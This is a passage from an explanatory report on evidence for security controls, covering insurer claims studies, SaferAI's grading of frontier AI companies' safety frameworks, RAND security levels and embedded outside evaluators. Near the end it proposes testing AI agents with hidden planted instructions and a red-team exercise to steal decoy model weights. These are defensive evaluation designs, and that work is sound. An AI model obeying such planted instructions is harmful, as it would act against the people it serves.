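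Insurers may be able to provide better evidence. In the survey, 35% of users gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified. Because these organisations didn't choose the scheme mainly out of concern for security, an insurer could compare their claims before and after certification with those of similar companies that had no such contract. It could also compare claims from similar companies at the scheme's two levels. Both levels require the same controls, so any difference would help to show the effect of the independent testing that companies pay for in a higher assurance tier.

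Organisations certified to a more demanding standard may still lack basic controls. The evaluators found 53 organisations that had a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but did not have one for Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% met only some of the five basic areas of control. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier finding that having a well-run security programme is not the same as having a secure system.

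### Which controls go with fewer claims

Other insurance studies look at individual controls instead of whole tiers. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later incidents. Companies that hardened their systems, by applying secure settings and turning off what they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Companies that fixed serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have one. Companies that used multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely to have one, a smaller difference than expected, and it worked well only when it covered all remote logins and administrator accounts.

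The questionnaires are self-reported, and the study can't isolate the effect of any single control because careful companies probably have many good ones at once. But its main result agrees with the Community Defense Model, in which secure configuration, a safeguard CIS includes in IG1, was the most effective against all five types of attack. The two studies used different methods and have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

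The cyber insurer Coalition scans its customers' systems, so it doesn't have to rely on self-reporting. Its 2024 claims report found that companies with a particular Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times more likely to make a claim. Attackers may have got in through the device, or the exposure may have been a sign of neglect elsewhere. An insurer has reason to charge more in either case, but a regulator deciding whether to ban the exposure needs to know which explanation is right.

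These studies provide good evidence for basic controls that an organisation applies everywhere, but much less evidence about higher tiers. None of them compares companies that stopped at IG1 with similar companies that completed IG2 or IG3, so the extra protection from the other 97 safeguards has only been estimated. It could be small for a shop and large for a software supplier, because the controls on software development start in IG2.

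### Grading AI developers' promises

Too few companies train the most capable models for this kind of insurance study to be possible. Most of the public evidence on their security comes from what they publish themselves.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more weight to the important criteria, and other team members reviewed the scores. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earned fewer points than a firm commitment.

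Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. A company that copied the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers acknowledge that their standard is ambitious for such a young field.

The scores for security varied more than those for any other kind of protection:

| Company | How clearly it states the security each capability level needs | How fully it describes its security measures |
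|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Not among the scores the researchers single out |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Not among the scores the researchers single out |
| Meta | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | Not among the scores the researchers single out | 74% |
| Microsoft | Not among the scores the researchers single out | 49% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 40% |
| xAI and Naver | Not among the scores the researchers single out | 0% |

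To judge a developer's security, a reader needs to know how much protection a dangerous model needs and how the developer will provide it. Meta was clear about the level of protection but gave almost no detail on its measures, while OpenAI detailed its measures but was unclear about the level. Amazon described its measures over nearly three pages, down to the type of encryption, whereas xAI wrote only that it had appropriate security standards in place.

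Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having an outside party confirm that their security was good enough, and both scored just 25% for it. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for showing that their measures would meet their own targets.

Stelling and colleagues based these scores on documents, and they make clear that practice may differ. A company with excellent security may say little about it, partly to avoid helping attackers, so xAI's 0% doesn't show that its weights are easy to steal. A company can also promise something and not do it. The researchers give the example of xAI releasing its Grok 4 model without the usual published report, despite a commitment to share test results. SaferAI also helped G42 write the policy that came third overall, a possible conflict of interest that the researchers disclose.

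The grades are also out of date for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have since revised their policies. The low scores still suggest that laws like California's, which hold developers to their own policies, often have little to enforce.

### Which security level developers have reached

No frontier developer appears to have published an independent assessment that places it on RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5. The most specific public estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, she placed most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3. She thought that a few advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were still much lower.

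Thiergart works with security staff at these companies, so her guess is better informed than most. But she called it her own estimate and didn't give a method or any company's level, and it is now a year and a half old. If she was right, most developers at the time couldn't reliably stop a criminal group or a determined insider. They may have improved since, but their models have also become much more valuable to steal.

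In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. It compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is only partly right, because METR works at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner or end the arrangement.

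OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The public should learn more from both arrangements than from a policy document, but perhaps not about the theft of weights. The four organisations mainly study what models can do, how they behave and how they work inside. Finding out whether a developer has reached SL3 takes other skills, such as breaking into networks, inspecting hardware and testing whether staff can be bribed. The developers would have to give specialists in those areas similar access.

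Illinois will go further in 2028, when its yearly independent audits of large frontier developers begin. These audits will be compulsory, so a developer can't avoid them by ending an agreement. They will be less useful for security if auditors mostly check whether a developer follows its own framework, because a vague framework is easy to follow. Auditors could provide much more information by reporting which of RAND's measures the developer has in place, even if the law doesn't require those measures.

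### The missing comparison for AI

None of these studies compares breaches under size-based and risk-based tiers for AI, and such a study may not exist yet. Organisations have had little time to produce the data, since CIS published its AI guides only in April.

An insurer with many customers of different sizes could study whether higher tiers prevent breaches. At the start, it would record two tiers for every AI system its customers use, one based on the organisation's headcount and the other on what the system can access and change. It would inspect the controls rather than ask customers about them, then count incidents over two years. It would have to count losses to the insured company's customers and other outsiders as well as the company's own.

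Systems that the two methods place in different tiers would be the most informative. If far-reaching systems at small companies caused much more harm than minor systems at large ones, size would be the worse guide. If they caused about the same amount, the case for using headcount would be stronger than it looks now.

This would show which method predicts harm better, but not whether the extra controls prevent it. To test that, the insurer could offer to pay for the higher tier at small companies with far-reaching systems, and choose by lottery which half gets it first and which half gets it after the study. The lottery would make careful companies about equally common in both groups.

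Finding enough companies would be difficult. The Cyentia Institute estimates that a company has a 9.3% chance of a significant incident per year. At that rate, a one-year trial would need about 470 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half. If only 1% of companies had a serious incident involving AI, the trial would need about 4,700 in each group, and there may not be that many. A cheaper trial could count successful test attacks instead. With the companies' permission, testers could send each agent the same set of hidden instructions and record how often it did something harmful. This would leave out attacks nobody had thought of, but it could give an answer within weeks.

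There are too few frontier developers for any trial of this kind. A developer could still test itself against one of RAND's levels, because each is defined by the attacker it should stop. To test a claim of SL3, it could hire ten experienced professionals, give them $1 million and several months, and let them try to steal a decoy file the size of the real weights. If they got it out, the developer hadn't reached SL3. If they failed, another team might still succeed, so the developer would need to repeat the test as its systems and attackers' methods changed.
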